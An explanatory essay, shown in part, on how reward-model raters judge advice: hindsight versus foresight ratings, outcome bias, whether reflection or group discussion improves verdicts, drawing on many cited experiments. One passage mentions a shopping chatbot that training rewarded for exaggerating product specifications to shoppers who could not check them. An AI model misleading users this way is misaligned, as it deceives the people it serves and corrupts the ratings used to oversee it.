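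Afterward, participants on average ranked urgency as the most important of the four factors. But urgency was unrelated to their 750 choices, while effort correlated clearly with them (0.60). Weighting the factors by participants' stated priorities predicted 57.7% of the choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on their actual choices predicted 61.3%.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong. Effort was a close second in the stated rankings, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. The gap between 57.7% and 61.3% is only 27 choices, and the better rule had an advantage because its weights came from the same group's behavior. The study tests whether people understand their own reasons. It can't show whether they would have been happy with the help, because nobody received a draft.

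That still matters for a developer who wants to correct only mistakes, because the reasons raters write down are often the best clue to what they got wrong. Those reasons may also change in retrospect. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they wrote while choosing and in 66% of those they wrote at the end. (The later explanations covered nearly three times as many topics each, which could account for much of the increase.)

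### Good advice with a bad result

The main objection to hindsight ratings is that decisions are marked down for bad luck. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students judged medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case involved a 55-year-old man with chest pain. Bypass surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man had died.

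The researchers had told the students to judge the thinking behind the decision and had given them everything the doctor knew, so the outcome was not evidence of whether the doctor had decided well. Across seven such comparisons, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points.

Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the surgery case to 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was larger and varied with whether the patient or the doctor made the decision, at 0.77 standard deviations for one and 1.1 for the other. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher when the surgery succeeded, so telling raters to ignore luck probably wouldn't solve the problem.

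Baron and Hershey think it can be reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment closely matches this case. The chatbot could see the specifications, the shoppers couldn't, and training had rewarded the chatbot for exaggerating. A shopper who lowers its rating after discovering the truth is being fair. The objection to judging by outcomes is much stronger when the advice is honest but uncertain and the rater already knows the odds.

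### Simulating many outcomes

The hindsight value in Liang and colleagues' formula is an average, so simulating many outcomes should make luck cancel out. Suppose one treatment works for 92% of patients and another for 80%, and a rater prefers whichever worked. With one simulated patient per treatment, the rater would prefer the worse treatment in about a quarter of the comparisons where only one treatment worked. With 100 patients per treatment, the worse treatment would have more successes less than 1% of the time.

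A system can also learn from one outcome per case if it sees enough cases. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 yes-or-no forecasts of real events. On a separate set of human-written questions, the model's average squared error fell by 27% and its probabilities became about twice as well calibrated.

But a formula scored those forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores log(p) if it happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 99% scores −1.39. Bad luck lowers individual scores, but the honest forecast still scores best in the long run.

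Human ratings given in hindsight can favor advice that leaves people worse off on average, even when the ratings are averaged over many outcomes. Suppose that applying for a grant costs $20 and gives a 10% chance of $1,000, so applying gains $80 on average. People who apply and win rate the advice to apply 5, and those who apply and lose rate it 2. People whose chatbot told them not to bother rate that advice 3. The advice to apply then averages 2.3, which is lower than the rating for the advice not to bother. Simulating more outcomes would make the 2.3 more precise but wouldn't change which advice is rated higher.

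Averaging works better in the surgery case. If 92% of the ratings are 0.85 and 8% are −0.05, the average is 0.78, so the decision to operate still looks right. Averaging works well when good advice usually succeeds, but it can undervalue good advice that usually fails and occasionally has a very large benefit. Training a reward model on such averages could make a chatbot too cautious.

It may be better to show the rater all the simulated outcomes together, such as "92 of 100 patients survived the operation and 8 died", and ask for a single verdict, so that no individual death or recovery dominates the judgment. This would be a foresight rating with accurate odds. Baron and Hershey's students also had accurate odds, but then they read how the operation ended.

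The odds are only as accurate as the simulator, though, and running it more often won't correct its mistakes. Real outcomes can reveal those mistakes, but they may take years to arrive, and by then the person may want different things. Real outcomes are therefore probably more useful for checking the simulator than for rating advice one case at a time. If 20 of the first 100 real patients die, the 8% figure is almost certainly wrong, and developers can correct it without asking anyone to rate the advice again.

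## Does thinking longer improve a judgment of value?

No source, test or outcome can show which goldfish poem is better, or whether it is right to kill one person to save five. People can still change their minds about such questions by reflecting on them alone. In the reading experiments an answer key showed that the unhurried verdicts were better. Here there is no key, so "better" has to mean something else. It could mean at least five things:

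- The person gives the same verdict on another day.
- The person's verdicts fit together, and don't depend on irrelevant details such as which option comes first.
- The person is happier with the choice weeks later.
- The verdict is closer to what experts say.
- The person compares both verdicts and stands by the later one.

Each of these tests can mislead. A rater who always picks the longer poem is stable and consistent without judging quality at all. Later satisfaction makes sense as a test for a picture on someone's wall, but a person can live happily with a bad moral verdict. Experts may have different tastes. The person's own endorsement is probably closest to what defenders of idealized judgment want, but someone who has spent ten minutes building a case for one poem may stand by it because of the effort.

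### A reward model made from a conversation

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built reflection into the reward model itself. They think people often form their preferences about unfamiliar questions while answering them, so their system talks each person through the question first and then makes a reward model for that person alone. In their first study, participants watched a blue agent move around a small grid of apples and garbage in which it and three gray agents each owned an orchard. They judged whether the blue agent behaved "respectfully". The system works like this:

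1. It sorts recordings of the agent into clusters of similar behavior and picks the most typical recording from each cluster.
2. The participant says whether the agent is respectful in each of these recordings, and why.
3. A language model (GPT-3.5) guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others. If the participant has mentioned only whether the agent stays in its own orchard, the model might ask about picking up garbage.
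4. The participant explains why each feature does or doesn't matter. If their view has changed, they go back to step 2.
5. The language model judges a new set of recordings and picks the one it is least sure about. Its uncertainty is U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give U = 0.2, and probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give U = 0.9.
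6. The participant judges that recording too and explains the verdict. In the full design, steps 5 and 6 repeat until U falls below a set limit, but the studies limited each participant to one round to save time.

The finished reward model is the language model with the whole conversation in its prompt, and it gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score. Blair and colleagues compared it with a version that chose examples the same way and collected explanations, but skipped the discussion of features in steps 3 and 4.

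In the first study, with 21 participants, the reflective version reached 68% accuracy and the plain version 59%. These figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful recordings so that the more common label doesn't dominate. In the second study, nine participants decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice could kill someone. The reflective version predicted 65% of their decisions and the plain version 53%, which is barely better than guessing. The gap amounts to between two and three of the 20 scenarios in each person's test.

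Ordinary neural networks did better in the second study. Blair and colleagues trained a small one on 30 of a participant's own labels, and it averaged 79%, although the reflective version had only six examples. The same approach reached 59% in the first study.

Participants labeled all 50 of their scenarios after the dialogue and none before it. The result shows that what people say while reflecting helps predict the labels they give right afterward, but not that the dialogue changed or improved those labels. Participants also labeled quickly, spending about 16 seconds on each label in the first study and 14 in the second.

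The dialogue may mostly have drawn out rules that people already had. Only one of the nine participants in the car study went back to revise their first answers, so changes of mind can't easily explain the 12-point gain. In the orchard study, seven of the 21 went back, and several said in interviews that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. That makes the reward model's accuracy harder to interpret. If the model mentions garbage and the participant then considers it when labeling, the idea ends up in both the conversation and the labels, and the reward model becomes more accurate whether or not garbage has anything to do with respect.

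### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Blair and colleagues' system relies on people's explanations, and labeling projects such as NVIDIA's collect them too. But when people have to explain a preference, they may change it to fit whatever they can explain.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) gave 49 students five strawberry jams to taste and rate. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while others wrote about why they had chosen their major. The ratings of those who analyzed the jams correlated only 0.11 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.55 for the other group, as The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports. In another experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analyzed their reasons moved away from expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every feature of every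 course. The "experts" on courses were other students, whose evaluations resemble hindsight ratings, so disagreeing with them is somewhat more worrying than disagreeing with jam tasters.

Two years later Wilson and some of his co-authors conceded that a person who likes a different jam from the experts hasn't obviously done anything wrong. So Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether people were happy with what they chose. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other half wrote about their studies. All of them then rated the posters and chose one to take home while the experimenter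 was out of the room. About 25 days later a different experimenter telephoned to ask, among other things, whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it.

| | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose a painting | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction, everyone | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Later satisfaction, less art education | 0.21 | −0.54 |
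| Later satisfaction, more art education | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The satisfaction scores are standardized, so 0 is roughly the average for everyone in the study. The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02). The pattern by education fits what Wilson and colleagues expected, but the study was too small to establish that education changes the effect.

The researchers think the humorous posters won over some of the women because it is easier to say what is good about a funny cat than what is good about a Monet. The women who wrote reasons gave about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. They adopted the attitude their reasons implied, took the poster home, stopped analyzing it, and returned to their usual taste. A reader comparing the goldfish poems could make the same mistake, because it is much easier to write that one poem rhymes neatly than to say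 why the other is moving.

The 14 women who wrote reasons and still took a painting don't fit this explanation very well. They also ended up less satisfied than the women who took a painting without writing reasons (−0.10 against 0.23). That gap could be chance in such small groups, or analyzing a choice may make people slightly less satisfied with it, even when they choose the same thing.

Neither the jam experiment nor the poster experiment seems to have been directly replicated, which is a serious weakness for such small studies. The MIT Press Reader article, from a book that defends conscious thinking, points out that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they were partly relying on memory. Five students in an early version explained each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more with the experts. Five people are too few to settle the question,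 but the delay might well be part of the problem.

The results from Wilson and colleagues are evidence only against making people write reasons before they choose. Wilson and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop thinking about their preferences. They note that people who concentrate on a feeling without trying to explain it don't show the same disruption, and that examining the reasons behind a feeling such as racial prejudice could do good.

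### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

If longer thinking helps anywhere, it should help professional philosophers with moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each participant read two stories, in random order, about a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In the "switch" story, someone diverts it to a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other story, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path or by dropping a person in front of it through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

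Half of the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they might respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering but could take as long as they liked. The instructions did slow people down, with the median time on the first story rising from 49 seconds to 98.

The order of the stories strongly affected people's ratings. On average, they rated switching 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Only 24% rated pushing and switching the same when the switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. Neither reflection nor philosophical training detectably reduced these effects, though the study was large enough to detect even a small reduction.

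Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, 32% of the philosophers took the gamble, compared with 79% when equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would die. Philosophers who said they were experts on this kind of effect showed it too, as did those who said they already had a settled opinion.

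Letting the order affect a judgment may not always be irrational. Someone who reads about the hiker first might notice that the switch also sacrifices one person for five, and so have a reason to judge it more harshly. But people who followed the reflection instructions should have thought of other versions in advance, which would have given them much the same reason in either order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that somebody may still find a rational explanation.

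Reflection did change people's answers, though. Those who reflected rated pushing and dropping as worse, and only 39% of them rated both of their stories the same, compared with 54% of the others. They drew sharper moral distinctions, but their answers depended on the order of the stories as much as before, so reflection didn't improve their answers by the standard of consistency.

The order effect replicates what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in different philosophers in 2012. They also found then that the order of the stories affected whether philosophers accepted the general principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2015 the order made no clear difference to this (59% accepted the principle after one order and 62% after the other). A principle may therefore be a little steadier than a verdict on a single case, although neither result is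 much evidence about what a month of thought would do.

### Time to weigh an argument

The best-known evidence in favor of reflection comes from *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012). In one experiment, people read about consensual sex between adult siblings, which most people condemn immediately, and then read either a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had some time to think before answering. This looks like real improvement, because someone weighing arguments properly should find a better argument more persuasive.

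The result did not replicate. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment again with 347 Czech students and then with 717, giving them either two minutes to think about the argument or none. The extra time made no difference in either sample to how much the strength of the argument mattered. Argument strength on its own had an effect only in the larger sample, and that effect was very small. Herec and colleagues say the effect of extra time could still exist in some settings or groups, but their samples were much larger than the original study's.

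Paxton and colleagues also tried to make people more reflective by giving them a short test of mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers before they judged moral dilemmas. These people were more willing to accept harm to a few for the sake of many. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce the paper's findings, at least one of them for this experiment. Even if the result had held up, the change would count as an improvement only to someone who already thought that benefiting many justifies harming a few.

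The kind of thinking may matter more than the amount. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) compared people told to think about reasons that would justify their answers to moral dilemmas with people told to go with their gut. The first experiment used 48 dilemmas, which varied whether an action would cause or prevent harm and whether its benefits outweighed its downsides. This made it possible to separate concern for moral rules from concern for consequences, which a single boxcar story can't do.

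In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons paid more attention to moral rules, regardless of how long they took. Their attention to consequences didn't change reliably. In the third experiment, people who stopped to think about their intuitions instead didn't show the same shift. This effect is better supported than Paxton and colleagues' because it appeared in three experiments, two of them preregistered.

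It still isn't clear that these people judged better. In the first experiment, the people who thought about reasons also knew they would have to justify some of their answers at the end. "It's wrong to kill" is easier to defend to a stranger than a calculation about lives, so some of them may have picked the answer that was easier to explain, like the students who took home a cat poster. Raters who know a supervisor will read their comments are in a similar position.

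Developers can probably avoid most of this by collecting the label before the reason. Ng and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people made a decision about a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for and against their choice. Participants rarely changed their decision, even when the reasons opposed it.

### Seven minutes on a policy

Writing alone about a question can also push people further toward the side they started on. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to think about a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Everyone read a neutral introduction and gave an opinion. For the next seven minutes, one group wrote about their view, what they knew and what an opponent might think. Another group discussed the same things with a chatbot that asked questions and avoided taking sides.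 A third watched an unrelated video. Everyone then gave their opinion again before a group discussion.

| Activity | Changed their rating on a seven-point scale | Switched between for, neutral and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Chatbot questions | 30.1% | 13.8% |

About one in six people in the video group changed their rating after seven minutes of thinking about something else, so writing accounts for only about six percentage points of the 23%. A labeling project that compared raters' first and second labels without such a group would mistakenly attribute many ordinary changes of opinion to reflection.

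People who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than people who watched the video, even though their instructions asked them to consider the other side. They also felt they understood the policy less well. This combination is odd, and it is hard to call it an improvement. Both effects were small, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so the shift toward extremes (p = 0.041) could easily be chance.

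The chatbot's questions changed more minds than writing did and gave people a better sense of why others disagreed. Li and colleagues do not call the changes of opinion good or bad, since they could come from better thinking or from subtle steering by the chatbot.

### Which questions benefit

The effect of more thought seems to depend partly on whether people can say what they care about. Wilson and colleagues contrast paintings with can openers, which people have only a few plausible reasons to like. Those reasons are probably the real ones, so explaining a choice of can opener shouldn't distort it.

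Extra thought seems to make little difference either way when a choice breaks down into a list of features. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment in which people read 40 facts about four imaginary cars. Of those who then solved puzzles, 60% picked the best car, against 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the choice. Many researchers failed to reproduce this, and in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the best option however they had spent the time. Raters who have read two product recommendations and know what they want from the product probably don't need ten more minutes to choose.

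For tastes that are hard to explain, such as which poem is better, the evidence suggests that writing down reasons first can make people's judgments worse, especially if they know little about the subject. That evidence is thin, and no one has directly replicated it in more than thirty years. It is still a better guide than the assumption that more analysis must help, because no comparable evidence supports that assumption for these judgments.

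On moral and political questions, more thought changes some people's answers, but these experiments don't show that the new answers are better by any of the five standards. People reliably pay more attention to moral rules when they think about reasons, but a minute or two of reflection doesn't reduce the effect of a question's order or wording on their answers. Developers would improve consistency more by showing raters each pair in both orders than by telling them to think harder.

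Reflection is most promising where Blair and colleagues found it useful, when a person has to apply a vague idea such as respect to unfamiliar cases. Talking it through helps a model predict what that person will say next. To find out whether the person's judgment also improves, researchers could collect labels before and after the dialogue, wait a week, then show people the pairs on which they changed their minds and ask which label they stand by, without saying which came first. None of these experiments did that, so nobody knows which label the participants would have chosen.

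## Does discussion among raters improve their verdicts?

Discussion gives raters facts and arguments they didn't already have. A colleague may have noticed that a citation is fake, or may understand an instruction that the rater misread. But people also change their answers to avoid being the odd one out, or because someone has argued well for the wrong side. Researchers can't tell from a changed label which of these happened, so the clearest evidence comes from tasks with an answer key, where they can check whether people moved toward the correct answer or away from it.

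### One opposing argument

The simplest kind of discussion doesn't need a conversation. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, asked online workers whether a sentence showed that a certain person had lived in a certain place. The rules are trickier than they look. A president counts as having lived in the country they lead, but someone who works in a city may never have lived there. The system works like this:

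1. A worker answers alone.
2. If nobody has yet written an argument for that answer, the worker writes one.
3. If someone has written an argument for the opposite answer, the worker reads it and either keeps or changes their own. They learn that someone disagrees, but not how many people do.
4. A program combines the workers' final answers, either by majority vote or by giving more weight to workers who seem more reliable.

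Drapeau and colleagues tested the idea on sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard. People who only answered got 59% right, compared with 71% for people who also wrote arguments and read opposing ones from the most accurate workers in an earlier run.

More than half of that gain did not come from other people's arguments, since workers who had to justify their answers scored 66% before they read an opposing view. Having to give reasons probably made them more careful, although workers who disliked writing may also have dropped out. Giving reasons seemed to make people choose worse posters, but the workers' task has explicit rules, so good reasons are much easier to put into words.

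An argument can persuade people even when it is wrong. In an early version of the system, bad arguments drew almost as many workers away from right answers as good arguments drew toward them. In a later test, workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one written by the researchers. About the same share of changes were correct in both cases.

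Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for workers who could resist bad arguments. To identify them, they tried questions from a law school admission test and the length of workers' own arguments, then settled on the reading level of those arguments. Workers who wrote more complex arguments improved their accuracy from 63% to 78% after reconsidering. With these workers and a budget of up to $1.20 per sentence, the full system reached 84%. Spending the same amount on independent answers gave 58% with a majority vote and 64% with the weighted method. Extra independent workers stopped helping after the first three or four, because most people were making the same mistake.

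### A conversation

Someone who writes an argument in advance can't respond to a particular reader's misunderstanding. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) let workers reply to each other. Workers first passed a training course, which included how to recognize a good argument, and then answered all the questions alone. The system then paired workers who had given different answers to the same question. On the task about where people had lived, each saw the other's answer and written reasons in a chat window. They could send as many messages as they liked, and either could end the chat. They didn't have to agree. Each kept or changed their answer, and could later discuss the same question with someone else.

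The researchers compared this with their own version of MicroTalk:

| | Reading one argument | Chatting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 6.8 | 16.7 |
| Average time | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Pay per worker each time | $0.05 | $0.50 |

Workers in the chat group had about one discussion per question. Including the 10 cents for the original answer and reasons, this cost roughly 60 cents per worker per question, compared with 9 to 14 cents in the other group. These figures exclude training costs.

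Discussion helped even more in a word game. Players saw a list of words and had to find the one that fitted a positive clue but no negative clue. With "suit" and "tie" as positive clues and "corporation" and "speed" as negative ones, "business", "card" and "knot" all look plausible. "Business" is too close to "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card". Discussion raised twelve players' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

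Nobody in the word game tried again without a discussion, so some of that gain could come from having a second try. The game also suits discussion unusually well. A player who hears that a knot is a unit of speed can see at once that "knot" is wrong, but no fact would settle an argument about the goldfish poems so quickly.

Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to see why people changed their answers. In the task about where people had lived, they attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. Transcripts may hide some conformity, though, since a worker who gives in just to end a chat is unlikely to say so. The researchers think discussion is probably unnecessary for ordinary training labels, because a larger number of quick labels may be better value, but they recommend it for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. A reward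 model developer could follow this advice by paying for discussion only on the held-out pairs.

### Which disagreements people can settle

People might change their answers in a chat merely because they learn that someone disagrees. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, using sentences about where people had lived or died and product reviews that might be sarcastic. Judging sarcasm depends much more on interpretation.

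Workers labeled ten items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed their disputed items by text, under invented names, in two rounds that started an hour apart. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and saw the others' final choices only in the next stage. Workers who completed everything earned $6 for about an hour's work, or at least $0.60 per person for each disputed item.

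Another 26 people saw how others had voted but did not discuss the sentences, and 24 simply answered again. On the sentences with known answers, only the people who had discussions became detectably more accurate. This is good evidence that the arguments mattered, though the comparison groups were too small to rule out a modest effect from seeing the votes.

Schaekermann and colleagues also report that their method discouraged people from following the majority. In groups split two to one, the original majority won about half the cases. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the result would look the same if the majority had won every case that was settled and the rest had stayed unresolved. The pay also gave people a reason to agree, since they were offered an extra $0.50 whenever every member chose the expert answer.

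Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members called the case subjective, thought the definition was fuzzy or saw evidence on both sides. The estimated odds of agreement were almost nine times lower when everyone called the case subjective than when nobody did. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because their group hadn't agreed.

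Groups settled disputes about sarcasm at least as often as disputes about where someone had lived. A developer can therefore get raters to agree on questions of interpretation, but their agreement isn't evidence that they were right. Even on the sentences with an answer key, groups that agreed were more likely to be wrong if more members thought the case needed an expert.

### Three specialists and a retina

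Developers can also use discussion to set the standard they test a model against. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause vision loss. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point severity scale. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on, partly online and partly live, until all three agreed.

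The majority vote of the specialists' original grades differed from their later consensus on 113 images, or 6%. The consensus was more severe on 97 of them and less severe on 16. By consensus, 210 images showed at least moderate disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of these and had graded 22 of the 25 as free of the disease.

Much of this was probably real improvement. The earliest signs are tiny bulges in blood vessels, which are easy to miss until someone points them out. The specialists also learned to recognize marks caused by dust or the camera lens. While grading a related condition, they found that some of them had been using the wrong rule for how close deposits had to be to the center of the retina.

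But the same three people produced both the original grades and the consensus, so the consensus isn't an independent check. One persuasive specialist who tended to grade severely could have created much the same pattern. A more detailed scan, or a record of which patients later lost vision, would be a better test.

The choice of standard changed the gaps between models' scores. Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a random image with at least moderate disease above a random image without it.

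| Model | Score against majority vote | Score against consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

A developer who relied on the majority vote could have missed a useful change. When the task was to detect even mild disease, sharper images raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but only slightly against the majority vote. For moderate disease, however, sharper images alone added less against the consensus (0.018) than against the majority vote (0.026).

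Krause and colleagues kept costs down by using ordinary grades for the 1.6 million training images and consensus grades for only the 3,737 images they used to choose the model's settings. They credit this smaller set with substantial improvements, and it may well have helped. But they also used more training data, sharper images and a newer type of network, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the specialists' discussions.

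### Discussion that ends in a rule

If a discussion produces a rule that other raters can apply, not every item needs one. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried this on two tasks, rating how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. Their method has five steps:

1. Each rater privately marks a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number.
2. A program measures how wide the ranges are, which indicates ambiguity, and how little they overlap, which indicates disagreement.
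3. Ambiguous items get more context, such as the comment that someone was replying to.
4. For disputed items, two or three new people mark their own ranges, see one another's and discuss the difference. They then propose a guideline for similar items, not a verdict on this one.
5. The researchers remove duplicate guidelines and add the rest to the instructions for a fresh set of raters.

The measure of disagreement allows for the fact that wide ranges overlap more by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, one rater's agreement with another is

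agreement = (width of the overlap / width of the rater's own range) − width of the other rater's range

Suppose one rater marks 0.2 to 0.4 and a second marks 0.3 to 0.5. The overlap is 0.1 wide, so agreement is 0.1/0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the second rater had marked 0.6 to 0.8, the ranges wouldn't overlap and agreement would be −0.2.

Among the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each task had only 50 items, so each figure is based on about five. Across all items, average disagreement rose slightly, but the change was not significant. The discussions cost about $8 per item, since four people earned $20 each for a session that covered ten items. That doesn't include pay for the raters who used the guidelines.

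Chen and Zhang measured agreement, not accuracy. One of their groups decided that opposites such as "light" and "dark" count as similar. Raters who follow that rule will agree more, but they might agree just as much if they all followed the opposite rule.

### Groups that make things worse

A group's verdict can be more extreme than its members' private views. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, made up of over 3,000 people. Jurors privately decided how much a defendant should pay as punishment, then deliberated and agreed on an amount. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median amount their members had chosen beforehand. Deliberation also made the awards more erratic, although averaging several people's views would normally make them steadier.

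Sunstein and colleagues think arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be instead of choosing a dollar amount, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. The retina specialists also moved toward severity, but they could point to a spot on the photograph, while a juror who argues for another million dollars has no comparable evidence. Discussion could also lead raters to judge a chatbot's answer as more harmful if it's easier to argue for caution than against it.

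Groups can also fail to share the facts that would make discussion worthwhile. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the candidate whom the facts favored. When each member knew only some of that candidate's strengths, although the group as a whole knew all of them, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate. Discussion tended to focus on facts that everyone already knew or that supported the members' existing preferences.

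The same thing could happen to raters. Suppose answer A has three equally important strengths and answer B has two. Three raters each notice both of B's strengths but only one of A's, a different one each, so all three prefer B before they talk. If they talk mainly about what they have all noticed, they'll become more confident in B, even though a combined list would favor A by three to two. Developers could reduce this risk by having each rater write down everything they noticed before the discussion starts.

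### Opinions on policy

Questions of value have no answer key, but researchers can still measure whether discussion changes people's minds. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) discusses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced. The organizers question a representative sample of the public, give people a chance to learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups, then question them again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. The second answers are labels that the participants gave after deliberation, but using them to describe everyone else's views means predicting what other people would conclude with the same opportunity.

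Opinions can change a great deal during deliberation. In a series of deliberative polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Participants had also learned about the subject, so the rise doesn't show that discussion changed their minds. Li and colleagues cite research on citizens' juries in which attitudes shifted more while people were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions.

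In their own experiment, people first watched an unrelated video, wrote alone or answered a chatbot's questions about a policy, then held a text discussion in groups of three. Most groups included both a supporter and an opponent of the policy. A language model scored every relevant message on qualities such as justification of claims and respect for counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored above the median for the video groups. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed, and writing alone made no detectable difference.

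The same AI model served as both the chatbot and the judge, so it might have given higher scores to people who had picked up its way of arguing. However, the researchers checked its scores against a different model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

Better discussions didn't lead to larger changes of opinion. The table shows average changes in points on a seven-point scale.

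| Preparation | Change before the discussion | Total change by the end | Narrowing of the gap within groups during discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Writing alone | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Chatbot questions | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

People who had talked to the chatbot changed their minds earlier, but the total change was almost the same in all three conditions. By the end, people had become less supportive, on average, of police use of live facial recognition and of work requirements for Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. Their views on public broadcasting hardly changed.

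Everyone took part in a discussion, so the study can't show how much of the final change came from talking. Opinions within each group did converge. Members gave their final opinions in a survey, not in front of the group, so they had little reason to pretend to agree. They may still have been swayed by how confident the others seemed rather than by what they said.

### Separating information from conformity

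A developer who wants raters to share information without pressuring one another can test whether information or pressure changes their labels. Each rater labels an item privately, the developer randomly chooses what the rater sees next, and the rater labels the item privately again.

| What the rater sees | Why they might change the label |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing new | They take a second look, or are simply inconsistent |
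| Other raters' votes | They conform, or infer that others noticed something |
| A fact, such as a failed software test | They learn something relevant |
| An argument without any votes | They find the reasoning or its facts convincing |
| A live discussion | Any of the above |

Suppose 10% of raters change their label when they are asked again with no new information, 15% when they see other raters' votes, and 30% when they read an argument without votes. The votes then account for about five percentage points and the argument for about 20. A rater who learns that two careful colleagues disagree with them has some reason to doubt their own answer, so following the votes isn't always a mistake.

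Researchers also need to randomize which side the argument supports. If raters switch to wrong answers as readily as to right ones, discussion is changing their labels without improving them. Schaekermann and colleagues included people who saw only the votes and people who saw nothing new, while Drapeau and colleagues randomly varied who had written the argument. Neither study combined all these comparisons. Researchers could run the full design on preference pairs, and it would work just as well with AI-written arguments.

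For the goldfish poems, where neither side is right, researchers could show every reader the same argument and randomly tell them that either one person or five people agreed with it. If readers switched more often when told that five people agreed, the number of supporters would explain the extra switches.

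## Is there one considered verdict to find?

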